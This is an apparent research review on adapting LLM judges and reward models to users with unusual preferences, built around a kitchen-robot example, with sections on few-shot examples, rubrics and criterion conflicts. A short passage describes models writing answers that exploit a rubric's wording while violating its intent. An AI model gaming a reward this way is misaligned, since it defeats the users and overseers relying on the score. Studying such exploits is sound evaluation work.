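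Reflection may not have produced the whole gain. The simpler prompt also left out the user's comments on the episodes where the judge was least confident. Several people in the first study changed their definition of respect during the dialogue, partly in response to GPT-4 Turbo's suggestions, and labelled the test episodes afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from users' definitions moving closer to the judge's. GPT-4 Turbo has defaults of its own, so a user with an atypical goal has some reason to be wary of its suggestions. Blair and colleagues trained no agents and reported no scores for a judge without user information.

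Asking about the least certain cases is efficient when the judge's errors are mostly in those cases. But the default may be confidently wrong about an atypical user. Suppose the kitchen judge gives an empty counter a 97 per cent chance of pleasing the cook with low vision and a half-wiped one 55 per cent. The confidence scores are 0.94 and 0.10, so the system asks her about the half-wiped counter and may never ask about the empty one. If she disagrees with the judge about the empty counter, the first stage, which looks for variety, is more likely to reveal it.

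### How many examples

Recent tests mostly find that the benefit levels off after a few examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator, varied the number of randomly chosen examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. In most cases the result changed little beyond three to five examples, though on one dataset two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen.

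He and colleagues, who had judges predict one annotator's choices between chatbot replies, found a similar plateau. The table gives the average accuracy for each number of examples:

| Examples from the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 50.3% | 51.9% |

Showing the judge one example gave slightly worse results than showing it none. On harmlessness, one example from the target annotator was no better than one from somebody else, but eight were 4 points better than eight from somebody else. On helpfulness, the target annotator's examples had a 4-point advantage with just one example, and the advantage stayed at about that level as more were added.

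As in the Ultimatum Game, adding reasons to the examples improved accuracy. The annotators watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud. Averaged over all models and numbers of examples, adding these explanations raised accuracy from 48.9 to 50.5 per cent on harmlessness and from 50.1 to 53.7 per cent on helpfulness. Adding logs of mouse movements and clicks lowered accuracy on both. In the configuration that He and colleagues recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, accuracy was 9.9 points above the default on harmlessness and 5.8 points above it on helpfulness.

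The annotators took just under a minute to label a case and another four and a half to five minutes to explain it. At that rate, a user would need about 45 minutes to label and explain eight examples, compared with less than eight minutes to label them alone.

The average gains were small, but examples helped much more for the annotators whom the unconditioned judges matched least. On harmlessness, those judges agreed with seven of the 21 annotators 40 per cent of the time or less. For these seven, the published figures imply that eight examples raised accuracy by an average of 23 points. For the other 14, accuracy fell by about 4 points. On helpfulness, accuracy rose by 9 points for the five annotators whom the unconditioned judges matched least and stayed level for the rest.

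That is encouraging for users with atypical goals, but the gain may have little to do with taste. The unconditioned judges almost never answered "neutral", and they matched one annotator only 12 per cent of the time. That annotator must have either chosen "neutral" often or disagreed with the judges extraordinarily often, and a few examples are enough to show a judge that someone often chooses "neutral".

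Other studies found almost no benefit. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), judges tried to predict how satisfied real users would be with a personalised research assistant. They were unreliable with no examples, and three or six examples didn't make them more accurate. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) gave judges one example for each possible label and found barely any improvement in most cases. The main exception was judging the fluency of summaries, where Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with people rose from 4.5 to 35.6 per cent. The human evaluators agreed on the examples used in that study, so the examples could clarify what a label meant but gave little information about how one person differs from another.

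### Examples that contradict the default

A user with an atypical goal needs the judge to follow her examples when they conflict with what it learned in training. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to think about this. They treat a language model as if it weighed two hypotheses about what the prompt calls for, and updated their odds by Bayes' rule:

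log odds after the examples = log odds before + evidence from the examples

Passing the log odds through the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the language model follows the new pattern, which rises along an S-shaped curve as examples are added. The first examples hardly change the language model's behaviour, the next few change it abruptly, and later ones change it little. The evidence from N examples grows in proportion to N raised to a power below 1, so each example adds less evidence than the one before. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and up to 128 examples, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data.

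Suppose the kitchen judge starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "clear the counter" over "leave the four items out in order", so the log odds for the cook's rule are −2.2. If N good examples add 1.1√N to the log odds, she needs four examples to reach even odds and 16 to reach 9 to 1 in her favour. If the judge had started at 81 to 1 against her, she would need 16 just to reach even odds. So if results averaged over many users plateau at four or five examples, that is weak evidence that four or five are enough for a user who disagrees with a strong default.

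The choice of examples matters because, under the formula, an example counts as evidence only to the extent that one rule predicts its label better than the other. Both rules predict that the cook dislikes spilled milk, so a hundred examples of spilled milk would leave the odds at 9 to 1.

Experiments with flipped labels test the conflict directly. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) showed eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters examples with swapped labels. For instance, positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled at least 90 per cent of the reviews correctly in two collections, so at most 10 per cent of its answers matched the flipped labels. After eight flipped examples, 52 or 53 per cent did. On news topics, which have more than two labels, only 21 per cent of answers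 matched the flipped labels.

Krishna Kumar concludes that examples can refine a small model's existing judgements but can't replace them. The film-review results also fit the middle of an S-curve. One flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so behaviour was still changing quickly when the experiment stopped. But a model that the examples had confused into answering at random would also match the flipped labels half the time. The paper's headline figure, an override rate of exactly zero, doesn't help to decide between these readings, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.

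Longer prompts may not be enough for small models. Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which small models struggled with flipped labels even after hundreds of examples, and other work in which models the size of GPT-3 eventually adopted them. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including some with 1 to 2 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as recognising hate speech.

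A flipped label is also a strange request, because the model has to use a word to mean its opposite. The cook wants an unusual ranking, but she uses words with their ordinary meanings and can explain the ranking. Her examples may therefore be easier to follow than flipped labels, particularly for a large current model, though none of these experiments tested a personal preference of this kind.

### Three kitchens for the cook

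If the cook picks her examples at random, she may waste most of them. About a quarter of the pairs she labelled earlier were default-opposed. Three pairs drawn at random from her 100 have a 42 per cent chance of including no default-opposed pairs, and eight have a 9 per cent chance.

She can do better by asking what else the judge might conclude from each example. Suppose she shows it one good kitchen, with the kettle, salt, oil and knife block out in order on a clean counter. This contradicts "clear the counter", but the judge could still infer that she likes things left out, or that she doesn't mind mess. Two more kitchens, each differing from the first in one respect, rule out the main alternatives:

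- Kitchen A is the good one, with the four items in order, the counter clean and everything else put away. She labels it "yes".
- Kitchen B has the four items in order, but with dirty pans and crumbs around them. She labels it "no".
- Kitchen C is as clean as A, but the salt and oil have changed places. She labels it "no".

| Rule the judge might infer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the four items out in order and tidy the rest | yes | no | no |
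| Clear the counter | no | no | no |
| Leave the four items in order and ignore the rest | yes | yes | no |
| Leave the four items out in any order and tidy the rest | yes | no | yes |
| Be untidy | yes | yes | yes |

Only the first rule fits all three labels. If she dropped any one kitchen, at least one wrong rule would also fit the remaining labels. Kitchen B is useful even though the default judge would also reject it, because A shows that some things may stay out, and without B the judge could wrongly extend that to the pans.

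The software that describes the kitchen must record the items' left-to-right order. If it writes only "kettle, oil, salt and knife block on counter" for both A and C, the judge receives identical descriptions with opposite labels.

The balance and order of the examples could matter too. Krishna Kumar mentions earlier findings that models favour the label that appears most often in the prompt and the one that appears last. With two "no" labels and one "yes", the judge might become too strict. Adding a second good kitchen would balance the labels, and running the same prompt with the kitchens in a different order would show whether order affects the verdicts.

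The three labels still don't settle what should happen when she buys a second bottle of oil, or when the kettle is in its place but the hot spout points towards her hand. She could add more example kitchens, or she could give a reason for the first label: she finds these things by reaching for them. That reason gives the judge a basis for deciding about the spout.

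## Giving the judge a written rubric

A user who can explain why one outcome is better than another can write the explanation as a rubric. The cook with low vision began to do this when she gave a reason for her first label. With a rubric she doesn't have to label any kitchens, and the judge can apply her criteria to arrangements she has never seen.

Her rubric might have four lines, with weights for how much each one matters to her:

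1. The kettle, salt, oil and knife block stand on the counter in that order from left to right (weight 5).
2. Everything else is put away (weight 2).
3. The counter is clean and dry (weight 2).
4. The floor is clean and the fridge door is shut (weight 1).

Suppose the robot produces two kitchens. In the cleared kitchen, everything is in the cupboards and every surface is spotless. The ordered kitchen is just as clean and has the four items in their places, but the robot has left a washed pan by the sink.

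### From criteria to a number

In holistic scoring, the prompt contains the whole rubric and the description of the kitchen, and the judge replies with one score, say from 1 to 5. This takes a single call, but the judge has to weigh the rubric lines itself, since the "weight 5" is only text in the prompt. A score of 3 also doesn't show which lines the kitchen failed.

With a checklist, the judge gives a separate verdict cₖ on each criterion, 1 for met and 0 for not met, and ordinary software combines the verdicts using the weights wₖ:

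r = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ

| Criterion | Weight | Cleared kitchen | Ordered kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four items in order | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything else put away | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Counter clean and dry | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor clean, fridge shut | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score r | | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The ordered kitchen wins, although a judge with no information about the cook would probably prefer the cleared one. Criteria that both kitchens meet don't affect which one wins, so the result depends on 5 points for the order against 2 for the pan. With equal weights, the two kitchens would tie at 0.75.

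The judge's default can still affect a single verdict. If the judge wrongly marks the first line as failed, the ordered kitchen drops to 0.3 and loses. The cook can avoid this by having software check that line, provided the robot's log records where each item stands. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such checks alongside a language-model judge. A check can add to the reward or act as a gate that any acceptable outcome must pass. If the cook made the order of the items a gate, the cleared kitchen would fail however clean it was.

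For criteria that software can't check, Jia and colleagues have the judge compare two outcomes. On each criterion it gives a verdict vₖ from −2 (the first outcome is much worse) to +2 (much better), and software again takes the weighted average:

s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

A judge comparing the ordered kitchen with the cleared one might give +2 on the first line, −1 on the second and 0 on the other two. The result is (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8 in favour of the ordered kitchen.

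Jia and colleagues prefer comparisons because a score for a single outcome is useful only if the judge applies the same standard across tasks, criteria and calls. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each episode, so they compare every outcome in a batch with one randomly chosen member. For eight kitchens, this takes 7 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Their judge also writes new criteria for each pair, guided by a general text on what good criteria look like. The cook would do better to use her own four lines in the same formula, because a judge that writes its own criteria could add "the counter is clear".

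### Detailed instructions and a learned sense of quality

A judge may give sensible scores under a rubric without relying on it much. To find out how much the instructions contribute, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, varied the prompt on eight datasets of summaries, stories, conversations and solved problems, which people had scored on a total of 34 criteria. The shortest prompt asked the judge only to rate quality from 1 to 5. A second prompt named the criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it. The full rubric also defined the criterion and described what earned each score.

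They also scored the texts with no instructions at all, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wordᵢ | task, earlier words) )

A text of n predictable words has a low perplexity. Nothing in the calculation refers to logic, fluency or any other criterion.

The table gives the average correlation with the human scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relation:

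| Judge | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

Naming the criterion accounted for almost all of GPT-4 Turbo's gain. Including the definition and score descriptions added only 0.001 for GPT-4 Turbo, made Phi-3 worse, and added more than 0.05 only for the two smallest models. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity correlated with the human scores at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompting.

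These judges are from 2024, but the comparison shows why agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge follows a rubric. People generally like fluent, coherent text, and judges trained on their preferences generally favor it too. A judge could ignore the definition of fluency and still agree with the annotators. The small gain from the full rubric might mean that the judges made little use of it, or that it mostly repeated what they had already learned.

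The less conventional criteria support the second explanation to some extent. Full rubrics helped most with what Murugadoss and colleagues call engagement, which includes whether a story is surprising or shows empathy. Between the shortest prompt and the full rubric, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.32 in one story dataset and from 0.19 to 0.34 in the other. So a written criterion contributes more when the judge has no ready-made standard for it. But most readers still think a surprising story is better, so these results don't test a rubric that rewards something the judge has learned to mark down, as the cook's first line does.

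### Judges trained to follow any criterion

Some researchers train a judge to apply whatever criterion the prompt contains. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 criteria, which they call principles, about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of an answer. They used 150 for training and kept the other 50 for a test called RABench.

The training data came from ten language models, which answered each question while trying to follow a criterion. Four other judges, all large commercial or open models, scored and ranked the answers. An algorithm then searched for the longest ranking in which at least three of the four judges supported the order of each pair. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs, without any human labels.

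The judge learned by reinforcement learning, with its own evaluations as the actions. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, read a criterion, a question and the answers, then wrote its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. It did this 20 times for each case. Each evaluation earned a reward:

reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × agreement with the four judges

The agreement term penalises a reversed pair more heavily when the two answers' reference scores are far apart. If the reference scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two brings a larger penalty than swapping the last two. Yu and colleagues trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each evaluation's reward with the average for the same case. When they instead trained the model to imitate the reference evaluations directly, it did worse on RABench than before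 any training.

They built RABench the same way, but two people also checked every ranking, and only those both accepted were kept. The test has 1,002 ranked lists, or 31,806 pairs. RewardAnything ordered 81.9 per cent of the pairs correctly on the 50 unseen criteria, compared with 71.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B before this training. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5 per cent, but it had an advantage because it was one of the four judges behind the reference rankings. RewardAnything had also learned from those four judges, so part of its gain may come from learning their particular way of interpreting a criterion.

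Yu and colleagues also trained and tested a version without any criteria. It still ordered 67.4 per cent of the pairs correctly, because answers that follow a criterion well also tend to be good in general. The ten models that wrote the answers differed greatly in ability, and a strong model is likely to be better both at following a request for "clear, concise language" and at answering the question.

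One of the paper's examples uses a less ordinary criterion, gentle teasing, to judge answers to a question about how to steal a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave 5 points to a playful reply that ends by advising against theft, 2 to a joking reply that explains which tools to bring, and only 1 to a serious refusal that lists legal alternatives, though most judges would probably rate the refusal highly. These scores follow the criterion, but RewardAnything's ranking of the same answers reverted to the usual preference and put the refusal above the joking reply that explains the tools. Training could therefore turn out differently depending on whether the software used the scores or the ranking as the reward.

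### PrincipleBench and R3

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their criteria from human comments. They started with written feedback on more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers. A language model extracted criteria from the comments, such as "code readability: no". They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model to say whether an answer meets a given criterion, with the score

r = log P("yes") − log P("no")

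The score is 0 when the two answers are equally probable and rises as "yes" becomes more probable.

Wang and colleagues kept a criterion only if each of the other annotators of the same answer had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million extracted criteria to about 100,000. The filter protects the training data from mistakes, but they acknowledge that it also removes criteria only one person cared about. The resulting judge can accept any criterion at test time, but it was trained on criteria that several people shared, most commonly clarity, accuracy and relevance.

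Their test, PrincipleBench, has 487 pairs in which all three annotators agreed that one answer meets a criterion and the other doesn't. The seven criteria are accuracy, clarity, relevance, no repetition, no missing information, following every requirement and using the right language. All seven are aspects of general answer quality. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which received no criterion, picked the right answer in 89.5 per cent of pairs. The criterion-following model did so in 91.6 per cent, a difference of about ten pairs.

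Anugraha, Tang and colleagues built R3, another judge for arbitrary rubrics, in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, R3 was trained on rubrics adapted from the annotation guidelines of more than ten existing datasets, with the datasets' own labels. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a 14-billion-parameter version of R3 scored 84.9 per cent on RM-Bench, which mostly tests correctness, but only 67.2 per cent on PrincipleBench, where RewardAnything scored 73.5 per cent. Some of the gap between these two judges and the Bradley-Terry model arises because judges that compare two answers had to pick the right one in both orders, while the Bradley-Terry model scores each answer separately. On another test, RewardAnything was right 77.1 per cent of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1 per cent when it came second.

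The formula for the minimum accuracy on default-opposed pairs shows how much these tests differ in how relevant they are to an atypical user. For RABench and PrincipleBench, the default in the table is the verdict of a closely related model given no criteria. The first row is Ma and colleagues' earlier result for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Test | Without criteria | With criteria | Minimum on default-opposed pairs |
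|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench, lifestyle | 75.9% | 99.1% | 96% |
| RABench | 67.4% | 81.9% | 44% |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5% | 91.6% | 20% |

The true figures for the last two may be much higher than the minimum. But a judge could score 91.6 per cent on PrincipleBench, the highest score of any scalar reward model there, and still stick to the default in four out of five contested cases.

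### Criteria that oppose ordinary quality

RM-Bench comes closer to testing a conflict between a criterion and a judge's default. Each of its hard pairs has a short, correct answer and a longer, better-formatted one with an error. Skywork-Reward, an ordinary reward model, was right on 89.3 per cent of the easy pairs but only 52.6 per cent of the hard ones, which suggests that it had learned to favour length and formatting. RewardAnything, told to put accuracy above style and length, scored 84.4 per cent on the hard pairs. Wang and colleagues put that score at 81.5 per cent after correcting an averaging error.

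So a written criterion can counteract a learned preference for length, but it does this by appealing to accuracy, which nearly everyone values and every judge's training rewards. The cook's request for objects on the counter lacks that support.

Yu and colleagues did write one criterion that clearly opposes ordinary quality, which was to favour long answers only and ignore accuracy completely. On the hard pairs, a judge that followed it would choose the wrong answer almost every time. Because they scored the results against the benchmark's correctness labels, this would count as almost total failure. They conclude that criteria work better when they give priority to correctness, and they report 82.5 per cent for the instruction to consider accuracy alone. That advice is useful for scoring well on RM-Bench, but for an atypical user who wanted the length criterion applied, the low score would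 have been a success. Relabelling the same pairs by length would directly test whether the judge follows a criterion that conflicts with ordinary quality.

### Letting a model write the rubric

A user who finds it hard to write criteria could ask a model to write them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge improves when it writes its own principles before scoring. The tests used difficult chat comparisons and answers to precise instructions. With its own principles, GPT-4o slipped slightly on both, from 76.1 to 75.9 per cent on the chat comparisons and from 56.0 to 55.6 on the instructions. Gemma-2-27B, a smaller model, rose from 59.1 to 64.0 on the chat comparisons but did not improve on the instructions.

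They then had GPT-4o write principles and score the answers four times per case, and kept only the principles that led to scores matching the known correct preference. These filtered principles raised GPT-4o to 77.8 and 57.5 per cent, and Gemma to 68.0 and 57.3. The judge could evidently apply good criteria but couldn't reliably identify them.

The filter used the correct answer to each case, so the principles it kept may have contained hints about that answer, and the gains are better treated as an upper limit. Liu and colleagues then trained a judge to write better principles by rewarding it when its scores matched known preferences. This helps with ordinary quality, because many such preferences are available. For the cook, an unaided judge would draft criteria from the same default she is trying to change. She could generate several drafts and keep those that reproduce her verdicts on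 a few kitchens, but that would require her to label kitchens again.

### The same judge with and without a rubric

The most direct check on a rubric is whether a judge predicts people's choices better with it than without it. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) treat this as one of four requirements for a good rubric, alongside clear wording, consistent scores and resistance to manipulation. They compared rubrics from six sources. Five, including their own method, derive criteria from preference pairs, and the sixth starts from a description of the task. Three judges used the rubrics to predict human preferences in four collections of chatbot answers.

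Average accuracy varied by less than 4 points with the choice of rubric, from 65.0 to 68.7 per cent. Having the judge score every criterion before its verdict, rather than read the whole rubric and decide at once, changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +2.7 points. Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, reached 65.8 or 67.0 per cent, depending on the prompt, with the improved version of Roy and colleagues' own rubric. It was more accurate with no rubric, so even a carefully built rubric can make a judge worse at predicting what people prefer. Roy and colleagues conclude that their rubrics suit judges with enough capacity to process them.

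The preferences in these collections come from many people, so the rubrics describe what those people tend to have in common. This pooling also affects how Roy and colleagues improved their rubric, which raised its average accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent. They checked how often the preferred answer scored higher on each criterion and dropped the criteria where this happened too rarely. They mention that length and brevity distinguish many pairs, but that the preferred answer scores higher on them only about half the time. Such a criterion is nearly useless for predicting pooled preferences. But this can happen because half the people prefer one direction and half the other, and for someone who always wants brevity, it may be the most important criterion in the rubric. The filter would help that person only if it were applied to her own choices.

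They also tested how easily an answer can satisfy a rubric's wording while violating its purpose. One language model read each criterion and wrote answers to exploit it, the judge scored them, and another model checked the high-scoring ones for violations. Attacks on the original rubric succeeded 46.4 per cent of the time. Rewriting the criteria, for instance by capping the score or stating what not to reward, lowered this to 36.0 per cent. These rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7 per cent of the violations that the checking model reported. A precise criterion can be easier to exploit because the attacker knows exactly what the answer has to satisfy. For example, a robot would get full marks on the cook's first line if it put the four items in the right order at the back of the counter, where she can't reach them.

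### The cost to the user

A written rubric requires no labels from the user. Yu and colleagues trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests gently and suggest alternatives, using one paragraph of criteria and 2,000 unlabelled prompts. RewardAnything supplied all the rewards. After training, the model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests, and more of its refusals offered constructive alternatives. By contrast, Roy and colleagues' method for discovering a rubric starts with 1,000 labelled pairs, far more than the cook could reasonably provide.

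She has to describe her goal in words that a judge can apply. This is easy for the order of four objects. It is harder for habits she follows without thinking, such as how far the kettle stands from the edge, and for conflicts between criteria that she hasn't yet encountered. Whenever the robot gets something wrong, she can revise a line of the rubric without retraining the judge, but the robot has to practise again under the new rewards.

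A rubric also lets her keep her reasons to herself. "Salt between the kettle and the oil" doesn't reveal that she has low vision. But without those reasons, the judge has little basis for deciding cases that the four lines don't cover, such as the direction of the kettle's spout.

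## Where a rubric leaves room for the judge's defaults

The cook can add a line about the kettle's spout to her rubric, but other gaps are harder to spot because every line looks complete. A rubric can list the right criteria without saying which one takes priority when they conflict, what a word such as "clean" covers, or how good a kitchen must be to earn a 4. The judge still returns a score, using its defaults for whatever the rubric leaves open.

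### Criteria that conflict

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate the problem with two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A offers walking or the bus and compares their cost and speed. Answer B briefly recommends one option. Each answer meets two of the four criteria:

| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
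| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Score of A | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score of B | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Both weightings are consistent with the rubric, which lists the criteria but doesn't rank them. To test whether a rubric determines a winner, Pan and colleagues calculate the difference between the two scores:

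difference = Σ wₖxₖ

The weights wₖ are defined as before, and xₖ is +1 if criterion k favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither. A verdict for A is supported only if the difference is positive under every admissible weighting, and a verdict for B only if it is negative under every one. In the travel example, the difference ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither verdict is supported. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner anyway without stating the extra assumption this requires.

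If the cook had written her four lines without weights, her rubric wouldn't determine a winner. The kitchen with the four items in order would beat the cleared one on the first line but lose on the second, because of the pan by the sink. She could settle this case by adding that the order matters most. But if the robot also left the counter wet, the ordered kitchen would lose on two lines. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are consistent with her ranking, yet the cleared kitchen would win by 0.6 to 0.5. For the ordered kitchen to win, she would have to say that the order outweighs tidiness and a clean counter together.

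#### How judges fill the gap

Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench from simple tasks such as comparing two numbers, with five yes-or-no criteria for each answer. In one pair, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but only A includes the required working and only B stays within the word limit. In the main version, the judge receives a list of which answer each criterion favours instead of the answers themselves. It may name a winner only if no criterion favours the other answer, and the prompt explicitly prohibits majority voting and made-up weights.

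Six open-weight judges, running without step-by-step reasoning, were right on all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict. They still named a winner on 9 to 81 per cent of the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, depending on the judge. Many of these choices changed when the two answers swapped places. In the 577 cases where a judge chose the same answer in both orders, it always chose the one that more criteria favoured.

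Counting the criteria met is a bad default for the cook, because it gives the order of the four items the same weight as each of the other three lines in the rubric. The same problem could affect anyone whose goal is unusual because one requirement overrides the rest.

Reasoning almost eliminated the errors. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. One of those two judgments described the four-to-one conflict among the criteria but still named the majority's choice.

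But reasoning can't supply a priority that the user never stated. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule on trade-offs, it never named a winner. Without any instruction on trade-offs, it named one in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those (29.8 per cent of all cases) it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, which may account for part of the difference.

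An everyday judging prompt is closer to the second condition. When Pan and colleagues asked the six open-weight judges only which answer was better overall, with a tie as an option, the judges picked a winner in 97 to 100 per cent of conflicts. That is reasonable if the application needs a winner, but the trade-off then comes from the judge.

#### Stating priorities and allowing abstention

A user who can't give each criterion an exact weight can set limits on the weights instead. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and named an overall winner. A rule that chose a chatbot only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none settled 78 per cent of comparisons. It contradicted the person's overall choice in 0.9 per cent of the settled comparisons where the person had one. Limiting each weight to between 20 and 40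 per cent also let a chatbot win if it was better on three criteria and worse on one. This settled another 2.5 per cent of comparisons, but 3.9 per cent of the new decisions were wrong.

Another set of limits let the safety criterion carry up to 55 per cent of the weight. Under those limits, the rule withheld a verdict in all 238 cases where safety alone opposed the other three criteria. The cook's first line needs at least that much protection. If no amount of tidiness can make up for a misplaced kettle, she should make the order a pass/fail requirement instead of weighting it.

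A user could also let software work out the limits from a few of her choices. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, in which four people compare each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall quality. For each of 80 raters, they took up to four earlier choices in which the criteria favoured different answers, and ruled out any weights that contradicted those choices. This settled only 110 more of the 4,847 test decisions. Where the rater had a clear preference, 15.1 per cent of the new verdicts were wrong. Using up to eight choices settled slightly fewer decisions. For two raters, no set of weights fitted even four choices. The cook would probably do better to state her main priority directly, though nobody has compared the two approaches.

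She can also let the judge abstain when her priorities don't settle a case. The software can then give both kitchens the same reward, so that the update favours neither, or set the pair aside for her to decide. In HUMAINE, the 20-to-40 limits left open 8.3 per cent of the decisions an equal-weight rule would have made, but these contained 54 per cent of that rule's outright errors. Asking a person about such cases is therefore a good use of her time.

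### Whose reading of a criterion counts

Even when the trade-off rule is fixed, two people can apply the same criterion differently. The cook checks whether the counter is "clean and dry" by running her hand over it, so a sticky patch bothers her but an old tea stain doesn't. A judge working from a camera's description might pass the sticky patch and fail the stain.

Pan and colleagues used MultiPref to measure how much this matters, without using a language-model judge. They predicted each rater's overall preference from scores on the three criteria, choosing an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With the rater's own scores, the prediction was wrong in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6 per cent. With the average of the other three raters' scores, it was wrong in 780 of the same cases, or 28.8 per cent. Scores from a single other rater gave a similar error rate,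 29.9 per cent on a slightly smaller set, so averaging did not cause the increase.

These figures probably overstate the effect of reading a criterion differently. A rater who already prefers one answer may mark it up on every criterion, which would make the 0.6 per cent look better than it should. The other raters may have done the same for the answer they preferred, so part of the 28.8 per cent may be disagreement about which answer is better. Still, a rubric with the right criteria can give the wrong verdict for a user if it is filled in with someone else's assessments.

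A strong judge can also assess the criteria differently from all the human raters. Pan and colleagues selected 23 pairs of answers where the criteria conflicted and all four raters agreed on which answer each criterion favoured. GPT-6.1-sol was told to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 usable responses. In all 16, it had found no conflict between the criteria, and its verdict followed correctly from that assessment.

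The cook should therefore check the judge line by line. If she compares only overall verdicts, she can miss a wrong reading of "clean" whenever another line decides the result. She could mark a few kitchens on each of her four lines and see where the judge's marks differ. She could then replace "clean and dry" with "no crumbs, grease or water that a hand would feel" and add an anchor case, a labelled example that fixes the meaning of a term. Hers could be a stained but smooth counter, labelled as a pass. If the description of the kitchen doesn't record whether the counter is sticky, the judge should answer "cannot tell" for that line.

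### Conventions that nobody wrote down

People who score by the same rubric often share habits that the rubric doesn't mention. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found signs of this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which compares human labels with the verdicts of three language-model judges and two "decision models". A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation.

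The clearest case was a set of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 5 on grammar and five other traits. The grammar levels differ only in the words they use for how common errors are: "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal", and "few or no". The three language-model judges and Jev, one of the decision models, matched the human grammar label on 0.4 to 19 per cent of the essays and scored them one to two levels too low on average. The human raters matched each other 50.4 per cent of the time.

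Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters had learned in training what "some errors" means for this group of students, while the judges had only the wording. The judges also read that level 5 meant "native-like facility", which may have made them stricter. Across all six traits, Jev's exact agreement with the labels was 13.4 per cent, but it rose to 50.4 per cent when Rao and Callison-Burch raised each of Jev's scores by one level. This was close to the raters' 51.4 per cent agreement with each other. So Jev ranked the essays reasonably, but its standard was too high. Rounding half-levels up in the labels caused a small part of the offset.

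Human raters also follow stranger conventions. One criterion for chatbot replies asked whether the reply made good use of a given fact. In 18 sampled cases there was no fact to use. The human label was "met" in all 18, but Jev answered "not met" in 16. These cases came from only three conversations, so they don't show how common the problem is. In another dataset, two of three raters called an answer "entirely accurate" even though it claimed that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. The judges took the description of the top level literally and marked the answer down.

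Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that this account is exploratory. They inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and didn't test them by changing the text. Results from Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, also partly contradict the account. In one of its scoring modes, Decider matched the essay labels 51 per cent of the time, as often as the raters matched each other, although it received the same criteria and no examples. Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for this result.

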